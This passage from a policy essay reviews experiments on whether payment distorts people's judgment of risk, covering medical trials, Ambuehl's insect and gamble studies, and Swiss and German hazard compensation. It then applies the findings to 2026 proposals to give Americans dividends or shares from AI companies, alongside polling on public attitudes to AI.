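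Bentley and Thacker reported a similar result in *The influence of risk and monetary payment on the research participation decision* (2004). They recruited students at five US pharmacy schools. Each student read a recruitment notice and a consent form for one imaginary study, with one of three levels of risk and one of three levels of payment. Higher pay made the students more willing to take part, but it did not seem to make them overlook the risks. Pharmacy students study side effects, however, so they are probably harder to mislead than most volunteers.

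Bentley and Thacker found that payment had some influence on whether students would hide that they had done something the study forbade, but no significant effect on whether they would fail to report a bad reaction.

Holly Fernandez Lynch and colleagues later tested concealment in a randomized survey experiment. Penn LDI's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility* reports that payment led people to lie about whether they were eligible, but larger payments did not lead to more lying. If that holds generally, money does encourage concealment, but cutting a large payment to a moderate one would not reduce it much.

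The main weakness of these surveys is that the choices are hypothetical, so students don't lose a large fee by refusing or risk illness by accepting.

### Patients deciding about real trials

Halpern and his colleagues therefore tested payment on patients who were deciding whether to join real trials, and published the results in 2021. One trial compared ways to help people with major depression stop smoking, and the other tested a program to get hospital patients walking. The researchers randomly assigned each patient an offer of nothing, $200 or $500 to join the smoking trial, or nothing, $100 or $300 to join the walking trial.

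Of the 654 people in the smoking trial's payment experiment, 22 percent of those offered nothing agreed to join, compared with 36 percent of those offered $200 and 47 percent of those offered $500. Payment made no clear difference among the 642 people in the walking trial's experiment, where the figures were 45, 48 and 43 percent. Halpern's explanation, reported in The Hospitalist, was that the walking trial carried less risk and patients were more willing to join it anyway, so money could probably sway fewer of them.

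Patients also rated the risk of the trial on a ten-point scale. The researchers reasoned that an undue inducement would weaken the link between a patient's risk rating and the decision to join. They found no evidence that payment did this in either trial. Larger offers also had no significant effect on how long patients spent on the risk sections of the consent form, how risky they thought the trial was, how well they understood it, or whether they felt coerced. Halpern's team concluded that regulators should relax restrictions on incentives in low-risk trials.

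Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021), in *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, welcomed the data but doubted that they settled the question. They pointed out that some experts define undue inducement as a distorted perception of risk, whereas Halpern's main test concerned how much perceived risk influenced the decision. The trials provide some evidence on perception, since patients offered more money did not rate the risk significantly lower.

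Ngo and colleagues also questioned the statistical threshold. Researchers cannot show that an effect is exactly zero, so Halpern's team chose the largest effect they would tolerate, an odds ratio of 2, and checked whether the data ruled out anything bigger. Ngo and colleagues imagine a payment that keeps enrollment at 40 percent however risky people think the study is. If high perceived risk would cut enrollment from 40 percent to 25 percent without payment, the odds of joining would halve from 2:3 to 1:3, and the payment would count as undue. If enrollment would fall only to 26 percent, the payment would be acceptable.

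Ngo and colleagues are right that data cannot determine where to put this line. In these trials, however, a much stricter line would have led to the same conclusion, because the upper limits of the estimates were 1.15 in the smoking trial and 0.99 in the walking trial.

In June 2026, Benson, Patel and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials*. They found smaller gaps in enrollment between Black and White patients where researchers had offered incentives, and suggested that money may help with barriers that are more common among Black participants. The original trials do not support the objection that payment puts more pressure on people who have less, because larger offers did not raise enrollment more among poorer patients or make patients feel more coerced.

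Both trials were low-risk. Healthy volunteers in early drug trials face more uncertainty, and many of them enroll repeatedly for the money. Fisher, Monahan and Walker (2019) interviewed 178 such volunteers from seven US clinics for *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials*. More than half had been in at least five studies. One man, who estimated that he had been in about seventy, compared the dose, the side effects and the pay before he enrolled, and would not take a drug that affected his nervous system. He and two other men said they would refuse certain studies whatever the fee.

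The volunteers did misjudge some risks, but often for reasons unrelated to money. For example, one woman thought the first group to receive a new drug was the safest because it got the lowest dose, while another volunteer worried about that group because nobody had taken the drug before. The consent process left gaps in volunteers' understanding, which they filled with assumptions and other participants' stories. Fisher and colleagues interviewed only people who had enrolled, and people tend to describe themselves as careful, so the interviews are weaker evidence than the trials. Still, the money does not seem to have blinded these volunteers to the risks.

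### Pay as a sign of danger

A large payment can also make people more alert to risk. In *Informative inducement*, Cryder, London and colleagues (2010) ran three experiments in 2007 and 2008 with a nationwide online sample and people from a northeastern US city. They described potentially risky studies and varied the pay. Higher pay made people more willing to take part, as usual, but it also made them think the study was riskier and spend more time looking at the risk information. Telling people explicitly that payment was linked to risk strengthened the connection between high pay and perceived risk.

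Treating payment as a clue to risk is the opposite of tunnel vision, and it also suggests that low pay can mislead. George Loewenstein, one of Cryder's co-authors, argued in Washington University in St. Louis' *Human guinea pigs link pay and risk levels* that people assume a study that pays little is not risky. Under the CIOMS guidelines, a dangerous trial may pay no more than a safe one of the same length, so a volunteer who judges risk by the fee will underestimate the danger. In Relias Media's *High pay*, Cryder advised ethics committees to have researchers tell participants whether the payment reflects the risk.

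Many people think payment should reflect risk. *An Ethical Analysis of Public Attitudes towards Controlled Human Infection Studies* reports a survey of 612 people in Singapore about studies in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Eighty percent chose the risk of serious side effects as the most important factor in setting the payment, and 67 percent agreed with paying volunteers the wage of unskilled laborers plus extra for risk.

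Hoffart and Scheibehenne (2019) note in *Pill or bill?* that people also associate high rewards with high risks outside medicine. But researchers have not found this effect in every experiment on trial payments. High pay made Cryder's participants more careful about the risks, but they were still more willing to join. Spending longer reading about the risks also doesn't guarantee that people consider them fairly, since someone who wants the money may be looking mainly for reassurance.

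### Paying people to eat insects

Sandro Ambuehl, an economist now at the University of Zurich, tested whether a larger payment leads people to look for reasons to say yes. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had warned that the more clinics pay women for their eggs, the more likely the women are to discount the risks. The same worry lies behind limits on payment for kidneys and surrogacy. Ambuehl could not legally buy kidneys in a laboratory, so he studied payments for eating insects, which is harmless but also unfamiliar, hard to value in money and possible to learn about selectively.

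In an experiment described in *The Ethics and Economics of Incentivizing the Uninformed*, Ambuehl (2017) offered participants either $3 or $30 to eat a set quantity of insects, such as mole crickets, silkworm pupae or beetle larvae. Some participants then chose between two videos, one about why you may want to eat insects and the other about why you may not, before deciding whether to eat them. Others were not offered a video, which allowed Ambuehl to measure how much the money changed decisions without one.

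People offered $30 were significantly more interested in the upsides of eating insects, and less interested in the downsides, than people offered $3. The larger payment also raised participation much more among people who could choose a video than among people who could not. This shows that their choice of information affected what they did, because the two groups would have responded similarly to the money if participants had already made up their minds and used the video only to calm themselves.

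According to an early summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Incentives change how we think* (2015), the higher offers made participants more willing to eat insects "at any price". This suggests that the money both compensated participants and changed what they expected the experience to be like. On its face, this is what the fertility doctors had feared.

### Why the search for encouragement can be rational

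Ambuehl nonetheless argues that a biased search for information does not prove that payment causes harm. He modeled how a perfectly rational person would behave if gathering information took time and effort, and found that she would act almost exactly as his participants did.

*Testing Undue Inducement* (Ambuehl 2022), an experiment registered with the American Economic Association, illustrates the reasoning. A participant decides whether to join a venture that may succeed or fail. If she joins, she receives €20, €30, €70 or €80, but if the venture fails, she must pay €100 in damages. Before deciding, she chooses one of two advisors. The cautious advisor never recommends a venture that will fail, but recommends only half of those that will succeed. The bold advisor recommends every venture that will succeed and half of those that will fail.

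Suppose half of all ventures succeed. When the payment is €20, the cautious advisor is better. Following the cautious advisor means joining a quarter of the time and gaining €20 each time, for an average gain of €5 a round. Following the bold advisor means gaining €20 half the time and losing €80 a quarter of the time, for an average loss of €10 a round.

When the payment is €80, following the cautious advisor earns an average of €20. Following the bold advisor earns €80 half the time and loses only €20 a quarter of the time, for an average of €35, so the bold advisor is now better. The two are equally good at a payment of €50.

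So a rational participant switches to the more encouraging advisor as the pay rises, and she ends up in more failures. At €20 she never joins a venture that fails, while at €80 she does so in one round out of four. She does this without fooling herself, because the higher pay changes what each mistake costs her. At €20, joining a bad venture costs her €80 and missing a good one costs her €20. At €80 these costs are reversed, so she has reason to worry more about missing a good venture. Similarly, a person offered $30 to eat a cricket loses more by refusing needlessly than a person offered $3, and has more reason to find out whether crickets are tolerable.

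The argument shows only that biased search is compatible with good judgment. A person who wanted the money and was deceiving himself would choose the encouraging video too. To tell good judgment from self-deception, Ambuehl needed to know whether people made good decisions by their own standards.

### Bad decisions and the case for a cap

The registered experiment comes close to testing whether people would disown their choices. In its second part, participants see the gambles from the first part again, without the advisors and without being told that they are the same ones. Ambuehl now tells them the correct odds, and they state the certain sum of money that would be worth as much to them as each gamble. If a participant took a gamble in the first part and values it at less than zero in the second, she made a mistake by her own standards.

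Ambuehl reported two experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024, one with 671 participants and one with 406. Econlife's *The impact of monetary incentives on decisions* identifies the larger one as the insect experiment. According to the abstract, which *Does high pay equal "undue inducement"?* (2024) reproduces, a substantial minority of participants made bad decisions, but higher payments did not magnify these decisions in a way that would justify permitting a transaction while capping payment for it.

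This conclusion depends on a test from Ambuehl's working paper *An Offer You Can't Refuse?* (2017). A cap on payment makes sense only if, under some weighting of benefits against harms, the transaction is acceptable at low pay but high pay makes things worse. Ambuehl looked for one and found none that fit his data.

A hypothetical example shows how the test works. Suppose that at $3, 40 people join, and 30 choose well while 10 make a mistake. At $30, 60 people join, and 46 choose well while 14 make a mistake. A regulator who allows the $3 offer must think that the harm of one mistake is no greater than the benefit of three good choices. The higher payment adds 16 good choices and 4 mistakes, or four good choices for every mistake, so this regulator has no reason to cap pay below $30, even though more people make mistakes.

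Suppose a $3 offer led to 30 good choices and 10 mistakes, and a $30 offer led to 35 good choices and 25 mistakes. A regulator who gives each mistake twice the weight of a good choice would accept the $3 offer, since 30 outweighs 20, and reject the $30 offer, since 50 outweighs 35. These results would justify a cap on payments, but Ambuehl's participants did not behave this way.

The result therefore leaves open whether people should be offered such transactions at all. Anyone who finds the mistakes intolerable at $30 would have to object at $3 as well. This is close to Emanuel's view that the real problem is a dangerous study, whatever it pays. Ambuehl wants researchers to repeat the experiments outside the laboratory, and thinks governments should reconsider their limits on payment unless the results are drastically different.

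### Who joins when the pay rises

Payment can also change who takes part, even if each person decides sensibly. In *Who Opts In?*, Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022) call this a composition effect. Higher pay disproportionately attracts people who find it hard to learn what they are getting into.

If you know exactly what life with one kidney is like, an extra $1,000 is unlikely to change your mind about selling one of yours. But if you have only a vague idea, the money is the clearest part of the offer, and a little more of it may persuade you.

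Ambuehl and colleagues state this formally. A person chooses how likely she is to join when joining is good for her (p_G) and when it is bad for her (p_B). She maximizes

μ·p_G·(π_G + m) + (1 − μ)·p_B·(π_B + m) − λ·c

Here μ is the chance that joining is good for her, and m is the payment. Before payment, joining is worth π_G to her in the good case and π_B in the bad one. c is the amount of information she needs to tell the cases apart, and λ is how hard it is for her to get information. Ambuehl and colleagues prove that raising m increases the chance of joining more for a person with a high λ than for one with a low λ, as long as neither is certain to join or to stay out.

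In an experiment at the University of Cologne, 584 students could each take a gamble that paid €2, €6 or €10 and had an even chance of costing €12. Each student was given a list of solved addition problems and could check as many of the answers as they liked. If most of the answers were correct, a student who took the gamble would lose nothing, and if most were wrong, the student would lose the €12. Some lists had about 25 problems and were quick to judge, while others had 100, with a nearly even split between right and wrong answers.

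The approximate results can be turned into a small example. Imagine 100 people with the easy list and 100 with the hard one.

| | Payment of €2 | Payment of €10 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the easy list who join | 40 | 55 |
| People with the hard list who join | 15 | 60 |
| Share of joiners who had the hard list | 27% | 52% |
| Joiners who lose money | about 7 of 55 (13%) | about 30 of 115 (26%) |

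The last row uses the students' success rates. Students who accepted with the easy list won about 90 percent of the time. Those who accepted with the hard list won 60 to 80 percent of the time, and less often when the pay was higher.

The higher payment doubles the share of joiners who are disappointed, but each of them loses less. A loser is down €10 at the low payment and only €2 at the high one, so total losses fall from about €70 to about €60, while the winners get five times as much. Money offsets the loss here because the loss is also in money. A volunteer whose liver is permanently damaged keeps his fee too, but few people would say that it made up for most of the harm.

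Ambuehl and colleagues also found the effect when they compared students with one another. They measured reluctance to check by asking how much each student would have to be paid to check a given number of sums. Among students who took the gamble with the hard list, the share who were especially reluctant rose from 37 percent when the payment was €2 to 53 percent when it was €10. Students who took the gamble at the higher payment also scored about three percentile points lower on a reasoning test, though this difference disappeared among students who were paid for doing well on the test.

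To check that the cause was the difficulty of learning rather than something like an appetite for risk, the researchers blurred most of the list and told students how many of the visible answers were right and wrong. Students could no longer choose how much to learn, and the composition effect disappeared.

Students knew that they chose less accurately with the harder lists, but they underestimated how much their accuracy fell. This matters for consent because people who think they understand a transaction have little reason to ask for help.

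Of these experiments, this one gives ethicists the most to worry about, because higher pay brings in more people who understand less of what they are consenting to, even if nobody reasons badly. Ambuehl and colleagues suggest stricter consent requirements, perhaps with a comprehension test, but do not conclude that governments should cap payments. In an earlier survey about paying egg donors, respondents were also much more concerned about women who had trouble understanding the procedure than about poorer women as such.

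Larger offers did not reduce understanding in Halpern's trials, but this need not contradict the composition effect. Ambuehl and colleagues predict that the effect is weak when a transaction is easy to understand, and a program of walking in a hospital corridor is easier to understand than most medical research.

### Differences from the AI offers

The risks in these experiments were small. The insects were harmless, the Cologne students could lose at most €10 of the €15 they started with, the participants in Ambuehl's registered experiment had €110 to cover a possible loss of €100, and Halpern's trials had modest risks. No ethics committee would let researchers expose people to a serious chance of death to see whether a fee distorts their judgment, so there is the least evidence about the dangers that worry people most. The payments were also modest, and we cannot tell from offers of $30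 or $500 how people would react to one that would change their lives.

The experiments also gave people something definite to learn. The Cologne students knew that their odds were even, and anyone patient enough could work out the right answer from the list. A parent can't find out by reading how likely AI is to help someone build a biological weapon, and experts disagree about it. The composition effect grows as information becomes harder to get, but it depends on people still being able to learn enough to tell a good offer from a bad one.

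Another difference is that laboratory participants received their money soon after deciding, whereas the SpaceX shares will stay locked for years. A yearly dividend would give households a reason to favor encouraging news about AI for as long as it lasted. The experiments cannot show whether households would do this, because each one measured a decision made soon after the offer.

The most important difference between these experiments and public decisions about AI is that participants chose for themselves. Someone who picked the wrong video had to eat the insects, and someone who trusted the bold advisor too much paid the damages. This gave them a reason to choose their information well, and Ambuehl's defense of biased search relies on it. A voter who owns AI shares and reads only reassuring articles loses almost nothing by being wrong, because one vote rarely changes her exposure to the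 risk, although millions of people making the same mistake would affect everyone. Towns that have been offered money to accept a hazardous facility are a closer comparison, because their residents share both the payment and the danger.

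## How people respond when paid to accept a hazard

### The Swiss nuclear waste survey

In spring 1993, while Switzerland was looking for a place to bury nuclear waste, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed people in the region concerned. They published the results in 1997 as *The Cost of Price Incentives*, and economists still cite the survey as a leading example of a payment that backfired.

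Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, describe a survey in which researchers first asked residents whether they would permit a nuclear waste repository in their community. Of those asked, 50.8 percent agreed, 44.9 percent were opposed, and the rest did not care where it went. The researchers then asked the same people again, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to pay every resident of the host community 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 francs a year, with the amount varying by respondent. The median household in the survey earned 5,250 francs a month, so the top sum would have given a couple nearly three months of median income every year.

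According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), support for accepting the hazard fell to 24.6 percent in a sample of 305 residents when they were offered payment, and the size of the offer made no significant difference. In a second sample of 206, support fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent.

Because the same people answered both questions, the fall cannot come from a difference between two groups. But being asked a second time may have led them to think they ought to reconsider. The money and the repository were also hypothetical, so respondents lost nothing by turning down 7,500 francs on principle.

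The finding that the amount made no difference is weaker than it looks because only 117 people heard the lowest offer and 86 the highest. With groups that small, a gap of up to about 12 percentage points between them could have been due to chance.

### Why a payment might lower support

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee thought the payment had crowded out civic duty. Some residents were willing to host the waste because the country had to put it somewhere and they felt they should do their part. Once parliament offered money, they judged hosting as a transaction.

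Frey and Jegen give two psychological reasons why paying people to do something might weaken their own motivation to do it. People who feel controlled by a payment stop thinking of the decision as their own. And people who would have acted out of public spirit lose the chance to show it, because others will assume they did it for the money. A payment that people experience as supportive can strengthen their motivation instead.

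The economic version of the theory compares two effects. A person chooses how much of something to do, P, so that the benefits B exceed the costs C by as much as possible. If E is an outside intervention such as a payment, the best choice of P changes with E as follows:

dP*/dE = (B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP)

The denominator is always positive, because each additional bit of effort brings a smaller benefit and a higher cost than the last. The sign therefore depends on the numerator. Payment lowers the cost of doing a little more, so C_PE is negative, which pushes P up. B_PE is the payment's effect on the satisfaction of doing a little more. If payment reduces that satisfaction, B_PE is negative too, and if it is larger in magnitude than C_PE, paying people makes them do less.

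Suppose a resident considers the repository a burden worth 6,000 francs a year to her, but values doing her duty at 7,000. Without payment she accepts, because duty outweighs the burden by 1,000 francs. If an offer of 2,500 francs destroys the whole value of doing her duty, she refuses, because the payment is 3,500 francs less than the burden. She would accept again if offered 7,500 francs. On this theory, acceptance should fall when a small payment is offered and recover as the payment grows. The Swiss researchers saw the fall but no clear recovery, either because the samples were too small to show it or because 7,500 francs was still too little.

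Other people may refuse because they see the payment as a bribe. This bribe effect is easy to confuse with crowding out, in which payment displaces a resident's sense of civic duty and so removes a reason to accept the waste. A resident who feels bribed has a new reason to refuse, even if she never felt any duty to host it. Frey and Jegen estimate that about a quarter of the respondents rejected the repository simply because it came with money, which fits either explanation.

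The rival explanation is that people take the money as a sign of danger. A resident who assumed the repository was safe may wonder why parliament is offering her so much to live near it. Patients and volunteers draw a similar inference from high pay in medical research, but Cryder and colleagues found that higher pay still made them more willing to join. Suspecting danger therefore need not reduce acceptance, and could halve support only if the added fear outweighed the attraction of the money.

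In the Swiss survey, offering money made people less willing to accept the hazard. All three explanations for this conflict with the fear of undue inducement, which is that money makes people too willing. If the survey is a good guide, a company that wants the public to accept a hazard would do better not to offer payment.

### Later tests

Frey and Jegen also describe a study of a proposed radioactive waste site in Pennsylvania. The developer offered townships jobs, cash and guaranteed house prices, and expected some to volunteer, but none did. Oberholzer-Gee and Howard Kunreuther then asked 509 township supervisors how they would vote in a referendum on the project, and how they would vote if the cash were tripled. After the researchers removed the effect of the extra public support that supervisors expected the money to bring, tripling the cash lowered the supervisors' own willingness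 to support the project by 11 percentage points. Because of that adjustment, the result doesn't show that the larger offer would have lost more votes.

The largest of these studies took place in Germany, where the government needed new power lines to carry renewable electricity. In *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, Simora, Frondel and Vance asked people how they would respond to hypothetical payments to the host community or to individuals. The survey had more than 10,000 participants, and the personal offers were €100 to €250 a year, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Population's acceptance of new power lines cannot be bought* (2018). The published version, *Do financial incentives increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2020), concluded that payments to communities had no effect on acceptance and that payments to individuals might lower it.

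Simora and colleagues give crowding out and the danger signal as possible causes but do not choose between them. The personal payments were much smaller than the Swiss ones, which could explain why they failed to raise support, but not why they may have lowered it.

Wind farms provide the most practical experience, because developers regularly pay nearby communities. Walker, Russel and Kurz note in *Community benefits or community bribes?* that such payments have met with cynicism in many places and that some people compare them to bribery. Breakey et al. (2025) likewise report that opponents consistently call these schemes bribes, but add that the schemes can encourage people to accept a project. Both can be true, because the people who call a payment a bribe may have opposed the wind farm from the start. If so, we can learn little from the accusation about how many supporters the project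 lost because of the payment.

Clean Energy Wire's *The wind farm saves our swimming pool* summarizes ten case studies by researchers at Germany's Agency for Renewable Energies. Many residents stayed critical of wind turbines near their homes despite the payments to their towns, including people who favored renewable energy in general. The mayor of Hünfelden, in Hesse, said the money had helped her argue for the turbines. Ten case studies cannot show how often payments work, and the mayor is not a neutral source, since she won her argument. The money she described went to things residents could see and share.

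According to *Nature Energy*'s *Community benefits can build bipartisan support for large-scale energy infrastructure*, community ownership and job creation seem to make both Democrats and Republicans in the United States more likely to support energy projects, and local officials underestimate this support. A community that owns a project also has some say over it, so the finding cannot be attributed to money alone.

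### What Swiss voters did

Swiss voters eventually decided on a real proposal for a repository at Wellenberg, in the village of Wolfenschiessen in the canton of Nidwalden. Under an agreement described in Année politique suisse's *Autorisation d'un dépôt pour déchets faiblement et moyennement radioactifs*, the village would receive 3.5 million francs a year for forty years, a total of 140 million. The canton's electricity company would get free power worth about the same amount each year.

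*Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* records that 63 percent of the village's voters agreed to host the company that would build and run the repository. In June 1995, however, 52.5 percent of voters across the canton rejected the mining concession that the project needed. In 2002, 57.5 percent of the canton's voters rejected a more limited test gallery, although NEI Magazine reported that the village, which stood to gain financially, was again in favor. In a later cantonal vote, according to World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant*, nearly 80 percent opposed the repository.

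These votes do not fit a simple account in which payment drives people away. The people nearest the danger, who stood to receive the most money, were the ones who voted yes, and more of them did so than in the unpaid version of the 1993 survey. But the payment was not randomly assigned, and the village may have wanted the jobs or trusted the engineers it had been talking to for years. The payment also went to the village budget rather than to individuals, which was the less damaging arrangement in the German study. Free electricity for the canton did not win over its voters.

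The 1993 finding that has held up best is that offering more money does not reliably increase support. The fall in support by half has not held up, since later studies found smaller falls or none, and a real village approved a paid offer by a wide margin. Researchers still do not agree on why payments sometimes backfire. Who receives the money also seems to matter. Payments to a community have caused less trouble than payments to individuals, and AI dividends and shares are payments to individuals.

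### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has paid its residents from oil wealth every year since 1982, the longest-running case of a whole population sharing the proceeds of a hazardous industry. The first dividend was $1,000, and most since then have been between a few hundred dollars and about $2,000. Oil development has also brought the state spills, including the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in 1989, and disputes over drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge.

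Researchers have studied the dividend's effects on employment, poverty and health much more than whether it makes Alaskans more willing to accept oil development. That would be hard to find out, because nearly all residents qualify and there is no comparable unpaid group. Oil also pays for much of the state government and has spared Alaskans a state income tax since 1980. Alaskans who favor drilling may do so because of the dividend, the public services, the lack of an income tax or a job on the North Slope.

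The design of Alaska's dividend weakens its link to drilling. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties go into the Permanent Fund, which invests them in stocks, bonds and property around the world. The dividend comes from the fund's investment earnings, so a new oil field adds little to next year's check. The Gwich'in people of northeastern Alaska have long opposed drilling in the Arctic refuge, and they receive the same dividend as other Alaskans.

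The evidence that Alaskans protect the dividend itself is much better. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than four in five voters rejected a proposal to spend part of the fund's earnings on state government. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker halved the dividend to help close a budget deficit, and its size dominated state politics for years. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full amount.

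This attachment could affect AI policy in a way that can't be observed in Alaska. Alaskans can defend the dividend without defending oil, because the fund has diversified. A fund that held only AI companies' shares, as in Senator Sanders's bill, would pay less if regulators slowed those companies. Its recipients might see a safety rule as a cut to their check, even if the check had never changed their view of the danger.

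### What Americans think of AI in 2026

Americans were uneasy about AI before the current offers. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults conducted in March, found that 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35 percent were excited about it. The share who thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent, and 74 percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate it.

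The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports similar views from a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March. Seventeen percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, and 42 percent expected a negative one.

Both surveys covered data centers, the nearest thing in AI to a waste repository. Quinnipiac University found that 65 percent opposed having one in their community and 24 percent supported it. In Annenberg's survey, 49 percent opposed new data centers in their area, 21 percent supported them, and 30 percent were neutral. The neutral share probably explains much of the difference in opposition.

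Quinnipiac also asked people for their reasons. Among supporters, 77 percent cited jobs and 53 percent tax revenue, so local benefits matter to the minority in favor. Among opponents, 72 percent cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. Opponents could choose only from these three reasons, so the poll cannot show how many object to what companies do with the computers inside. Even if a town were fully compensated for its power bills, some residents might still think that nobody should build AI systems.

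Trust in the companies is low. In June, the survey firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults about the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Forty-three percent thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and a third did not know enough to say. Anthropic and the US government were then in a public dispute over the safety of a new model. Thirty percent trusted the government more to judge the model's safety, 14 percent trusted Anthropic more, and 56 percent said they did not know enough about the dispute to have an opinion.

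People who suspect that a company's safety proposals are self-serving may well suspect its gifts too. That would make a bribe effect more likely for shares that a company hands out than for a dividend set by law, but pollsters have not asked about this. Crowding out seems less likely with either kind of payment. Half of the Swiss respondents were willing to take the waste without payment, perhaps because the country already had it, but few Americans seem to feel a comparable duty to put up with AI.

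### Polls on sharing the wealth

In the same June survey, Verasight asked about a law requiring AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public, which is the core of Sanders's bill. It randomly chose whether to tell respondents that the idea was his. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) gives these results for the version without his name, alongside answers on safety rules:

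| Proposal | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund | 69% | 82% | 59% |
| Require companies to disclose safety test results | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Require independent review of the most powerful models | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| Let the government block the release of a risky system | 81% | 83% | 80% |

When the question named Sanders, overall support for the transfer fell to 64 percent, and to 48 percent among Republicans.

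The 69 percent probably overstates how firmly people hold this view. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) notes that redistribution tends to poll better in the abstract than in its details, and that people might answer differently if asked about trade-offs such as lost investment. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a separate survey of 1,000 adults in early June, who could choose any of seven policies they would ask for. The most popular was a tax on AI companies and data centers to fund a dividend for all Americans, but only 39.9 percent chose it. Free retraining got 37.3 percent. About twice as many people wanted to ban AI (17.7 percent) as wanted to do nothing (8.7 percent).

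Just Capital, a nonprofit that polls Americans on how companies behave, found that 65 percent think everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from AI (*65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*). Almost every group's favorite method was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. The exception was the youngest adults, who leaned toward public ownership, share transfers, and spending on retraining and AI safety.

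### Why wanting a share does not mean accepting the risk

A poll question about who should receive the profits of AI presupposes that companies will build it. Suppose a woman who wants AI development to stop scores a halt at 0, AI with a dividend at −7 and AI without one at −10. She will tell a pollster that she supports the dividend, but she will vote for a halt if she gets the chance. Someone who is delighted with AI, and scores it at +10 without a dividend and +13 with one, will give the pollster the same answer.

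To learn whether a respondent accepts the risk, a pollster would have to ask her to compare AI plus a dividend with slower AI or no AI. Verasight's survey comes closer to this than the others because it asked the same people about the stock transfer and the safety rules. If 69 percent support transferring half of the companies' stock and 81 percent support a government power to block risky systems, at least 50 percent must support both. So at least seven in ten supporters of the transfer also want the government to be able to stop a release.

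Support for a blocking power shows only that most people who want the money do not want it in place of control. They may still accept AI, just as someone can want airlines to publish crash reports and still be happy to fly.

Most heavy users of AI, who already benefit from it, also want to limit it. In August, Just Capital found that 78 percent of Americans who use AI every day supported pausing or slowing its development so that each release could be evaluated more carefully. In Annenberg's survey, 43 percent of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country said the government had done too little to regulate it. That figure is rough, because the group was only about 7 percent of the sample, or fewer than a hundred people.

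All of these people answered before anyone had received a share or a dividend. A yearly check might change their views in a way that the promise of one does not. Data from Just Capital (2026) could serve as a baseline. Only 26 percent of Americans thought that a broader economic downturn would be a major problem if AI development paused, and 30 percent said the same of job losses at AI companies and the firms that build for them. These percentages might rise if a large dividend gave every household something to lose from a pause.

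### The experiment that nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a larger AI dividend, or a larger payment to people living near a data center, makes recipients more willing to accept the risk. Verasight's randomized question varied only the name of the politician behind the proposal.

*What AI Speaks for Your Community* (Wu, Han and Ren, 2025) examines how local people might respond to a proposed data center, using language models to simulate 1,000 residents of Taylor County, Texas. When OpenAI's GPT-5 played the residents, 43.6 percent were positive and 54.2 percent neutral. Almost none were opposed, whereas Quinnipiac found that 65 percent of real Americans were. The answers also depended on the model. Ninety-one percent of the residents played by Alibaba's Qwen expected positive economic effects, compared with 20 percent of those played by GPT-5. Wu and colleagues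 caution that synthetic opinions may not substitute for the views of the communities involved.

An experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could randomly tell people that they would receive no dividend, $100 a year or $1,000 a year, and vary whether the money came from a company or a law. They would then ask how dangerous people think AI is and whether they would support a pause. If larger sums lowered support for a pause without changing beliefs about danger, people would be knowingly trading safety for money. If larger sums also made AI seem safer, that would be the first direct evidence that the money distorts judgment. If larger sums raised support for a pause, that would repeat the Swiss finding that payment can reduce acceptance.

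The SpaceX gift may allow a test with real assets. Only children can have Trump Accounts, so researchers could compare parents whose youngest child is just young enough to qualify with parents whose youngest is just too old. The two groups should otherwise be much alike. But the gift is small, so if it didn't change parents' views, researchers would still know little about the effect of a $1,000 dividend every year.

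## The argument that AI benefits buy acquiescence

Critics of the AI offers seldom set out their case in full. At its strongest, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The people making the offers want to soften opposition to AI, or the offers will soften it whatever anyone intends.
2. The offers do this by handing people a gift or a stake, without giving them any new reason to think the risk is smaller.
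3. The risk is one that many people would otherwise reasonably refuse.
4. So the acceptance that the offers produce does not justify exposing people to the risk.

The argument as it stands does not establish its conclusion, because all three premises are also true of a commercial diver, and most people think her agreement justifies sending her down. Her employer wants to overcome her reluctance, her wage does not make the seabed safer, and she would sensibly refuse the work without it. A critic therefore has to explain how the public's position differs from hers. She can turn the job down, she is the one who faces the danger, and the safety inspector doesn't own part of the company. People who receive AI shares or dividends may have none of these protections.

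### Why the donors give

The companies say it is imperative to share the gains from AI because it may disrupt people's work, Pollard and Grantham-Philips report. Anthropic has put $200 million into studying AI's economic effects and says that about a fifth of its shares, counting the new fund, will serve the public good. OpenAI presents a government stake as a way to give the public a share of the gains, according to Axios.

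Musk seems to have made his pledge partly out of rivalry. Nitzberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk pledges to give every child in America a SpaceX share* that Musk had just urged Anthropic to distribute its shares directly to the public instead of holding them in a fund.

President Trump made the most direct statement that sharing the money would change people's minds. In June he told reporters that Americans could benefit from AI's success, and "by doing that, they're going to like it better", Fortune (2026) reported. However, he was describing a partnership he hoped to arrange, and the companies' executives have not said anything so direct.

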